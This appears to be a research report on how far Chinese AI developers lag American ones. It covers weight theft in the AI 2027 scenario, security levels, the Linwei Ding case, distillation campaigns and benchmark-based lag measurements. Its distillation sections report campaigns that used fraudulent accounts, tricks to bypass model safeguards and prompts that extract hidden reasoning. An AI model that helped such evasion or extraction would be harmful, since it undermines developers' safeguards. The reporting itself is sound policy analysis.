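A theft may not change public benchmark scores. The thief can use a stolen model for its own research without releasing it, and releasing it would risk exposing the theft. Stolen secrets would eventually raise the scores of the follower's public models, but outsiders would struggle to tell that rise from one caused by the follower's own discoveries.

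### What DeepCent gains from Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders debate in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

China gains more by waiting to steal a model, because later models can do more of the research. Stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would have made Chinese research nearly 50% faster. By January 2027, Agent-2 can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

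The scenario gives no figure for DeepCent's lag just after the theft. OpenBrain was still training Agent-2 in January, so the copy is probably about a month old, which would match the example above. By August the lag is two months. An increase of one month in six implies a c of about 0.83, close to the 0.8 calculated earlier from DeepCent's shortage of compute. So the scenario's figures are consistent with each other, although DeepCent also had help from a spy until August.

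If DeepCent had stayed six months behind OpenBrain, its AI in August would have been like OpenBrain's in February, with a research speed multiplier of between 3 and 4. In the story, DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10. Once the multiplier is adjusted for growth in compute, the theft more than doubles DeepCent's overall pace.

The theft also has drawbacks for China, because the White House responds by sending military and intelligence staff to strengthen OpenBrain's security, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Russia's spies also steal secrets from American AI companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could make much use of them.

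### Security levels for weights and for secrets

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each based on the strongest kind of attacker that a developer can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Budget for one operation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
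| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, splits the scale into one for weights and one for secrets. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the attacker matched to that level from stealing its best model within two months. It reaches a level for secrets if it can keep that attacker from getting more than a tenth of its most useful new findings each month.

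He expects secrets to be much harder to protect than the weights. A month's most important findings fit into about ten kilobytes of text, and researchers carry many of them in their heads. The weights take up terabytes and are stored in a few data centres.

| Period | OpenBrain, weights | DeepCent, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | DeepCent, secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Level 2 | Low priority | Weak even against near-amateurs | Minimal, since its work is largely open |
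| 2026 | Rises to level 3 | Level 3 from about mid-year | Below level 3 | Level 2 |
| 2027 | Level 4 after the theft, level 5 around the end of the year | Level 5 a few months before OpenBrain | Improves but stays below level 5 | Level 4 around mid-year |
| 2028 | Level 5 | Level 5 | Reaches level 5 | No date for level 5 |

DeepCent moves faster in 2027 because the state has already gathered researchers and chips in one place. Until it steals Agent-2, DeepCent has little reason to keep its algorithms secret, because they are too far behind to help the Americans.

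Dean also estimates how many OpenBrain employees could leak secrets. In 2026, about 2,000 of them can see a substantial share of the newest secrets, and he assumes that China has recruited or coerced about 1% of this group, or 20 people. OpenBrain later cuts access to about 200 people and then to 100. Dean checked his starting rate of 0.5% against the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. That is a reasonable starting point, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the true figure is 5 people or 50.

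Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights in late 2024, and thought Google might be at level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the protections for the lower levels for secrets. Both are outsiders' judgements of what companies probably do.

Higher security levels can slow the leader down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 for secrets to require isolated buildings, strict vetting and limits on travel and remote work. At level 5, some researchers might have to live on site. If such measures slowed research by 10%, the leader would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. The theft in the example shortened the lead by five months, so the measures would still be worth it if they prevented a theft like that at least once every four years or so.

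### One theft or several?

China steals weights only once in *AI 2027*. One reader suggested that it might do so more than once or twice, but someone who had commented on the scenario before its release replied that there would be little time for more. OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would already cover two of the three. Progress is also so fast that China could fit in only a few operations lasting a month or more.

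In the story, Agent-3 is hard to steal because it takes up about ten terabytes and OpenBrain limits how quickly data can leave its data centres. A second theft would take over three months, and American intelligence expects to notice the preparations.

The same commenter now doubts that these limits would be enough. Developers are moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Better compression could also shrink the files. The commenter guesses that China would have stolen the results of this later training from Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too, though a single theft remains plausible.

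The lag depends heavily on the number of thefts. In the earlier example, a follower with a fifth of the compute is 6.6 months behind a year after a single theft. If it steals another month-old model halfway through the year, it ends the year 3.8 months behind. A writer who assumes the leader's security holds after the first theft should therefore explain what changed.

### The case of Linwei Ding

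Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). While still at Google, he founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology.

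NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He took no model weights. Secrets like these could help a follower build better chips or get more work out of the ones it has. The effect would show up first in the follower's available compute, perhaps only after years of engineering.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the Justice Department's first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government when he took the files.

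The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

The Ding case is good evidence that one insider can take a great deal of valuable material in a year, but poor evidence of how many months theft takes off a lead. To convict Ding of theft, prosecutors didn't have to prove that a Chinese developer had trained a better model with what he took. Since the August ruling, writers also can't cite the case as a proven example of spying for a state.

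Court records are an even weaker guide to how often states steal weights. A state that had copied a frontier model would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might not notice the theft or might keep quiet about it. Even if the theft became known, prosecutors would need a suspect they could bring to trial. Most of the security professionals Dean polled expected a state to steal a frontier American model before 2030.

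If anyone in China had stolen a month-old frontier model by December 2025 and released it at full strength, China's lag in Epoch AI's series should have dropped well below four months, but four months is the minimum in the series. Public test scores might not reveal a theft if the developer used the stolen model only for its own research.

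## How much do distillation and publication help followers catch up?

A follower can learn a great deal from the leader without breaking into its computers, by paying to use its models, reading its papers, downloading any models it gives away and hiring its staff. Any such flow of knowledge that speeds up the follower is called a spillover. The most disputed spillover is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

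### How far each spillover can take a follower

| Spillover | How far it takes the follower | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a public service | Near the leader | The new model learns selected skills from a model the leader has already released |
| Using the leader's models as research tools | Near the leader | The follower works faster, but the leader has tools at least as good |
| Published papers | Near the leader | The follower still has to train a model with the method, and the leader moves on in the meantime |
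| Open-weight releases | Up to the leader, if it releases its best model, and past it with enough further training | The follower gets the whole model at once |
| Staff who move | Near the leader | New employees know the leader's methods up to the day they left, and mostly in their own field |
| Knowing that something can be done | Near the leader, after much work | The follower can skip some dead ends but has to find the method itself |

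Leading developers rarely release the weights of their best models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored ten ECI points below the closed GPT-5. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a rival that built on gpt-oss-120b would have started more than eight months behind GPT-5.

Spillovers pass on only what the leader already has, so a follower needs something of its own to overtake, such as more chips or a new idea. According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September 2026, arguing that China can never get ahead in AI because it distils American models. That is true of a developer that only copies, but one that also makes discoveries could still overtake.

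It is often hard to tell which spillover helped. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after the first reasoning models appeared. Knowing that the approach worked may have been enough to lead DeepSeek to the right method. But Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* notes that OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of using its data without permission.

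### A race with spillovers

Suppose the leader improves at a steady speed of v points a year. Without spillovers, the follower would improve at cv, where c is a fraction below 1. Spillovers help more when the follower is further behind, because it has more to copy. If G is the capability gap and spillovers close it at a rate of s per year, then:

dG/dt = v − cv − sG

The gap stops changing when spillovers exactly make up for the follower's slower research, which happens at G = (1 − c)v/s. Dividing by the leader's speed gives the lag:

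Lag = (1 − c)/s years

With c = 0.5 and s = 1, the lag settles at six months. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the gap is 7 points. The follower then gains 7 points a year from its own research and 7 from spillovers, so it keeps pace with the leader without catching up.

The formula for the lag no longer includes the leader's speed v, so faster progress still widens the gap without lengthening the lag, as long as c and s stay the same. If AI also helped followers copy faster, s would rise and the lag would shrink.

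Cutting s lengthens the lag slowly. If s falls from 1 to 0.5, the lag eventually doubles to 12 months, but it is only 8.4 months after one year and 9.8 after two. If spillovers stop completely, the lag keeps growing by six months every year.

With spillovers, a follower has less and less to copy as it closes in on a paused leader, and it takes ln(1/c)/s years to catch up. In the example, that is 8.3 months, even though the follower started only six months behind. After a six-month pause, the leader would still be ahead by about 1.3 months of progress at its old pace. This supports Kokotajlo's expectation that an American slowdown would slow China too.

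The formula assumes that followers can learn from the leader's newest work immediately. If they can copy only what the leader had two months ago, they settle six months behind that older work and eight months behind the leader's newest work. The lag between public releases would still be six months if followers released their own models immediately.

### Fake accounts and millions of exchanges

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway. In a June 2026 letter to two senators, the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with almost 25,000 accounts.

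| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

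Music Business Worldwide reports that the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Each account therefore averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy ordinary customer could match. Anthropic says that resellers run the accounts and open new ones when it bans the old ones. One reseller network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

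The simplest way to distil is to collect an existing model's good answers and train the new model to imitate them. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, giving itself worked examples to train on. Developers of reasoning models usually hide the full reasoning from users, so rivals try to extract or reconstruct it.

Anthropic also found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from its highest-scoring attempts. Claude is hard to surpass by imitation alone, but a model trained this way could in principle do better than Claude on the tasks it practises, provided that Claude can recognise answers that are better than its own.

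Distillers can also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Most of the delay after a public release therefore probably comes from collecting the data and training on it.

Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is fairly good evidence of who ran the campaigns, but it doesn't show how much the campaigns improved the developers' models.

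The number of exchanges with a leader's model isn't a good measure of how much distillation helps a follower. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and produced 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If small sets of well-chosen answers are useful, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped it more than millions of routine ones.

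### Washington's case and China's answers

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent a memo on distillation to government departments in April 2026. He described "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts and tricks to bypass the models' safeguards. But he wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. This is an official's assessment without measurements, but it supports the view that distillation brings a follower close to the leader but not level with it.

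The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, writes in *Adversarial Distillation* that a distilled model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute the developer has for training. Tighter chip controls could therefore lengthen the lag in two ways, by slowing the follower's own research (lower c) and by limiting how much it can distil (lower s).

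In September, the FBI and two other American security agencies issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the agencies accused Chinese developers of making development significantly faster and cheaper by extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development.

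DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. The ministry added that American developers had disclosed extensively distilling Chinese models.

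The ministry is right that distillation is common, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI object to rivals distilling their models without permission, which their terms of service restrict. But permission doesn't affect the size of the lead, because a model learns the same thing from an answer whether the developer bought it or obtained it through a fake account.

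### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design, as The Straits Times reports.

No one has measured how much of followers' progress comes from distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions against the developers, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. The security agencies published their stronger claim some months later, but they inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and a company can put a lot of effort into distillation for only a modest gain.

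A controlled study would train the same starting model twice with the same amount of compute, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without, and compare the results on new tasks. Researchers could do this with a small model, but the result might differ for Kimi K3 because the benefit depends on the training data and the amount of compute. Repeating the study for Kimi K3 would require Moonshot's training data and a great deal of compute.

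China has trailed by seven months on average. In the spillover model, if c is 0.53 (the value used earlier for a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute), spillovers must close the gap at a rate of about 0.8 per year to hold the lag at seven months. The table shows what the lag would be two years after the United States stopped all distillation, if everything else stayed the same.

| Distillation's share of all spillovers | Lag two years after it stops |
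|---|---|
| A quarter | 8.6 months |
| Half | 10.9 months |
| Three quarters | 14 months |
| All | 18.3 months |

If distillation made up half of the spillovers, stopping it would not be enough to reach the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario. Anthropic also wants to close the loopholes on chips, which would slow Chinese research and make that lead easier to reach.

The results depend just as much on c, which is a guess. If Chinese developers could work at 90% of American speed without help, spillovers that closed the gap at a rate of less than 0.2 per year would be enough to explain the same seven-month lag. Ending all spillovers for two years would then add only 2.4 months to the lag. The observed lag could come from talented researchers who copy little or from weaker ones who copy a lot, so it can't settle the dispute between the American official and the two insiders.

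Comparing how quickly followers catch up in different skills might provide better evidence. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, Anthropic has disrupted further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, all aimed at generally available models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models' coding ability to everyone but restrict their most advanced hacking ability. If distillation explains most of the catch-up, Chinese models should match American ones much sooner in ordinary coding than in restricted kinds of hacking.

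Kimi K3 fits this pattern: it had no lag in front-end code but was far behind on the hacking test ExploitBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits less well, since it was also far behind on PortBench, an ordinary software test. Developers also choose which skills to work on, and some Chinese developers now deliberately remove hacking skills. So far, the pattern is only weak evidence that distillation matters a lot.

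American companies have begun to resist distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts through the Forum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. But Just Security reports that they share only a limited amount because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. Alibaba's alleged campaign began two months after Anthropic announced stronger defences and was nearly twice as large as the three earlier ones combined. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the defences hadn't ended large-scale distillation.

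If companies blocked distillation, followers could still use the same models as tools in their own AI research, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do. A researcher can ask Claude to find a bug in a training program without training anything on the answer, and the request looks like any other programmer's. Such help raises c, and companies would find it much harder to detect than tens of thousands of similar prompts sent for distillation.

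### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

Followers would reach old capabilities even if they never touched the leader's models, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two steps. Hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

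Performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. As both improve, they have two effects:

- **Access effect:** reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can afford it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance, so the leader also moves ahead.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with a new capability, followed by the medium-sized company and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities the other two can't yet afford. A capability can therefore become available to everyone without the leader losing its lead.

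In one example, training an image-recognition system to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's old level after about 21 months. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years before, which gives a delay of 24 months.

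These delays apply if everyone gets the better algorithms, and the formal model has no separate term for spillovers. If the leader kept all its algorithms secret and the follower found none of its own, only cheaper hardware would help the follower. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a tenfold cost reduction would take more than six and a half years. A real follower would make some discoveries itself, so its delay would fall between these two cases.

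China's average lag of seven months is much shorter than even the 21 months, although America had around ten times as much compute in 2026. This may be because the leading laboratories' training runs differ in compute by much less than a factor of ten, or because Chinese developers benefit from something beyond general progress in efficiency, such as distillation or unusually good research. The comparison is rough, since costs may fall faster for today's language models than they did for image recognition.

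Pilz and colleagues also describe conditions that would change the outcome. If a task has a ceiling, the leader eventually has little left to gain and followers catch up. Systems that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy long ago. If the leader increases its budget faster than followers do, its lead grows. In a contest such as financial trading, even a small advantage can bring most of the reward.

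### Are developers becoming more secretive?

Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. They conclude that leading developers have become reluctant to publish and that better algorithms now spread mainly when employees change companies.

Two publications from one company are weak evidence about a whole industry, and they provide no evidence about 2026. But rivals can benefit from published methods, so developers still have a reason to keep their methods secret. *AI 2040*'s plan to publish almost all research would use the law to reverse the trend toward secrecy.

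If papers matter less and staff moves matter more, laboratories that recruit from one another should gain the most. That probably favours American rivals over Chinese ones, because researchers can change employers more easily than they can move abroad. Greater secrecy could then lengthen the American lead over China without adding much to the leading company's lead over its American rivals. This section has no figures on how many researchers move or how much they pass on, so a scenario writer would have to assume this effect.

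The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese developers are starting to withhold their best models. Alibaba did not release the parameters of its latest flagship model, but Moonshot offered Kimi K3 for download, and it was the strongest Chinese model when it came out.

If more Chinese laboratories close their best models, the lag between open-weight and closed models would grow first. Over time, China's weaker laboratories could also fall behind its stronger ones. According to research cited by Just Security, a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from American models, and others then pick them up from published techniques and open-weight releases. If those few stopped publishing and releasing, the others would have to distil the American models themselves or do more of their own research. American developers that build on Chinese open-weight models would also lose a source of new models.

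## Which measures have matched the catch-up seen since 2023?

The lag in months between the best American and the best Chinese models has matched the catch-up since 2023 most closely. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 Chinese developers beat the scores of seven more American frontier models, on average seven months after each came out. Compute ratios implied a lag of ten months or more, and percentage gaps gave no date.

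### The record

| Comparison | Period | Result on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| United States and China | January to 1 September 2026 | 7.3 months on average, between 5.3 and 9.6 |
| Closed and open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Closed and open-weight models | January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months and 8 points on average |
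| Laboratories, counting models | February 2024 to June 2026 | 17 leading models, each on top for about seven weeks (median) |
| Laboratories, counting companies | February 2024 to June 2026 | 9 changes of company |

The first row is Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, which stops in December 2025. The second continues it with Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. The lag in the second row is counted from the release of the last American frontier model that the best Chinese model matched to within one point. Counting from the first American model that was clearly better gives an average of 6.0 months instead of 7.3. The longer count fits Epoch's minimum of four months better, because DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, but not o1, released only one month earlier.

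By the longer count, the lag averaged 6.3 months between R1's release and the end of 2025. The rise to 7.3 months is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that China was catching up.

The rows for open-weight models come from Epoch AI's separate comparison of open and closed models. Their lag of three or four months looks much shorter than the seven months for Chinese models, even though the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. Much of the difference comes from Epoch's more generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up.

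By 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one, so it was the follower in both comparisons, 5.9 to 6.8 months behind. On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese and open-weight models were probably different. The best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba had offered earlier models in its Max line only as a service, and if Qwen3.7-Max was closed too, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was at least 7.9 months behind, compared with 7.1 for Qwen3.7-Max.

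Later figures are less complete. Tom's Hardware reports a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The article also attributes to Epoch a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That figure probably comes from a narrower finding listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, that in October GLM-5.3 matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber skills. This makes the figure weak evidence about the overall lag.

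### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days, more than three and a half times as long as any model since. Epoch AI dates the end of its lead to 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Other developers needed longer:

| Group | First model to score above GPT-4 | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 11.6 |
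| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 14.0 |
| Open-weight developers | Llama 3.1-405B, from Meta | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 |
| Chinese developers | Qwen2.5-72B, from Alibaba | 19 September 2024 | 18.2 |

These dates are based on the September 2026 scores, and a model must score strictly higher to count. Epoch got 14 months for China by using older scores and counting models within one point of each other as equal. On the newer scores, the best Chinese model of May 2024, DeepSeek-V2, is 1.6 points below GPT-4, so it no longer counts as a match. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B gets within a point in June, almost 15 months after GPT-4.

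Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The frontier had therefore hardly moved in a year, and the lag in months was long partly because the leader had progressed slowly. GPT-4's lead of about a year was also unusual. The next-longest stay at the top, by o1, lasted 98 days, so a forecast that treated GPT-4's lead as typical would have overestimated the next leader's.

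### Seventeen models but nine changes of company

OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, so the count of 17 leading models makes the race between companies look more even than it was. In eight of the 17 cases, OpenAI replaced its own model. The lead passed from one company to another nine times. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

*AI 2027* puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. The next table shows how far each company was behind the leading model at the time. The lower figure is the time since the first frontier model that was clearly better than the company's, and the higher figure is the time since the last frontier model the company had matched.

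| Follower | Lag on 31 December 2025, with OpenAI leading | Lag on 1 September 2026, with Anthropic leading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | Level, within one point |
| Anthropic | 1.4 to 2.8 months | Leader |
| Google | 0.7 to 1.4 months | 5.9 to 6.8 months |
| xAI | 4.8 to 6.7 months | 5.9 to 6.8 months |
| Meta | 15.6 to 18.4 months | 6.8 to 8.7 months |
| Best Chinese developer | 6.7 to 8.5 months | 5.9 to 6.8 months |

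At the end of 2025, only xAI was clearly inside the scenario's range. Google and Anthropic were less than three months behind the leader, and Meta was much further back. By September 2026, Google, xAI and Meta all fitted the range, but OpenAI was level with the leader. The range therefore fitted the middle of the field fairly well but missed the closest rival on both dates. That rival, which was weeks rather than months behind, matters most to a leader considering a pause.

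AI 2027's forecast for China was more accurate. The scenario, published in April 2025, put DeepCent, its fictional Chinese AI company, about six months behind in mid-2026. On 1 July 2026 the best Chinese model was 6.6 to 7.4 months behind.

The September column also shows that equating one American company with the United States can be misleading. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best models from Google, xAI and Meta. The margins of error overlap, so the four developers were roughly level, about half a year behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

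### Why eight points can equal four months

Epoch AI found an 8-point gap for open-weight models in early 2026. At a rate of 14 to 15 points a year, that gap equals 6.4 to 6.9 months, but Epoch gives the lag as four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty.

Epoch estimates the uncertainty in ECI scores by repeatedly drawing a new sample from all its benchmark results and recalculating every score. It treats an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. An open model can therefore qualify even when its best estimate is lower.

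For example, Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points in the scores Epoch used in May, below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on 18 November 2025. Going by the best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore 6.3 months behind on 28 May. If the margin of error is wide enough for it to count as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), the lag starts only with the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February and is 3.7 months.

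Epoch's average lag is six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one. The rest of the difference is probably because counting from the first closed model that scored above the open one gives a shorter lag than a trend line does.

Open-weight models therefore lag by four months even under assumptions that favor them. Six to seven months is the better central estimate, and the better choice for a scenario that needs a single number for these models.

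### Is the measure stable?

The lag in months has been fairly stable since R1, at between about four and ten. The gap in points has moved much more. On the day OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the best Chinese model was 13.6 points behind. Five weeks later, R1 cut the gap to 3.0 points. In spring 2026 it was back above 10, and Kimi K3 then reduced it to 5.2.

Someone could support almost any claim about catching up by choosing two of these dates. An average over several months is harder to cherry-pick. From January to 1 September 2026, the gap averaged 8.2 points. That is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, which agrees well with the lag counted from release dates.

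Points on the Artificial Analysis index are less stable because the company changes its tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, three points below Claude Fable 5's score in June. In late November, Tom's Hardware put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so the scores don't show how much of the gap's growth from 3 points to 18 reflects a real change in the lead.

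### Do evaluators agree?

Different tests have given fairly similar estimates of the lead in months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while Epoch's scores give 6.5 to 8.5 months. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a gap of about six months, and Epoch's scores give 6.9 to 8.3. The two organisations use different tests and scales, so their agreement lends the estimates some support.

The agreement between two other sources is weaker evidence, because they are probably repeating one estimate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* and Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) both put the lag at six and a half months and give the same compute ratio. Heffernan takes the lag from an analysis of the ECI by the Institute for Progress.

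Indices can also show the gap between developers moving in different directions, as scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI did in July. The Artificial Analysis trend lines projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027. That now looks unlikely, even allowing for the new tests, because Moonshot was 18 points behind in late November.

Percentage measures have matched the catch-up worst. Stanford HAI put the gap between the US and China at 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June, after a year in which the gap averaged 10 to 15%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, which the state-owned newspaper also called the lowest on record.

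Taken in order, these figures would imply that the American lead tripled between March and May and then shrank by two thirds. On the ECI, the gap averaged 9.6 points in May and 8.7 in June, a fall of about a tenth, while Bloomberg's percentage fell by a third.

### Can developers tune for it?

Developers can tune their models to somewhat improve their results on any measure that uses test scores, but not their compute ratio. A writer can still choose a convenient way of counting chips when calculating that ratio.

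Moonshot's launch figures for Kimi K3 show how much the choice of tests can affect how models compare. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber skills or very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics.

The ECI is harder to tune models for because it covers more than 50 benchmarks and accounts for their difficulty. Tuning can still affect it, since some of its results come from the developers themselves. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, the true lag is somewhat longer than the index shows. Private tests such as CAISI's PortBench are the best protection against tuning, but few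 exist and outsiders can't check them.

### Did the lag predict the next catch-up?

Epoch's seven-month average implies that a Chinese model will beat each new American frontier model about seven months after its release. Epoch calculated the average in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet beaten o3, so results since then are a fair test of that forecast.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Delay |
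|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 months |
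| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 months |

The average delay is 7.1 months. The simple forecast would have been wrong by about a month in a typical case and by 2.4 months in the worst. That is a good result for a crude rule, but all seven rows come from only four Chinese models, so they are closer to four independent tests than seven.

No Chinese model had beaten GPT-5.4 Pro by 1 September, almost six months after its release on 5 March 2026. This doesn't contradict the rule, but the table includes only models that China has already caught up with.

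### Did a tenfold compute advantage give the lag it implied?

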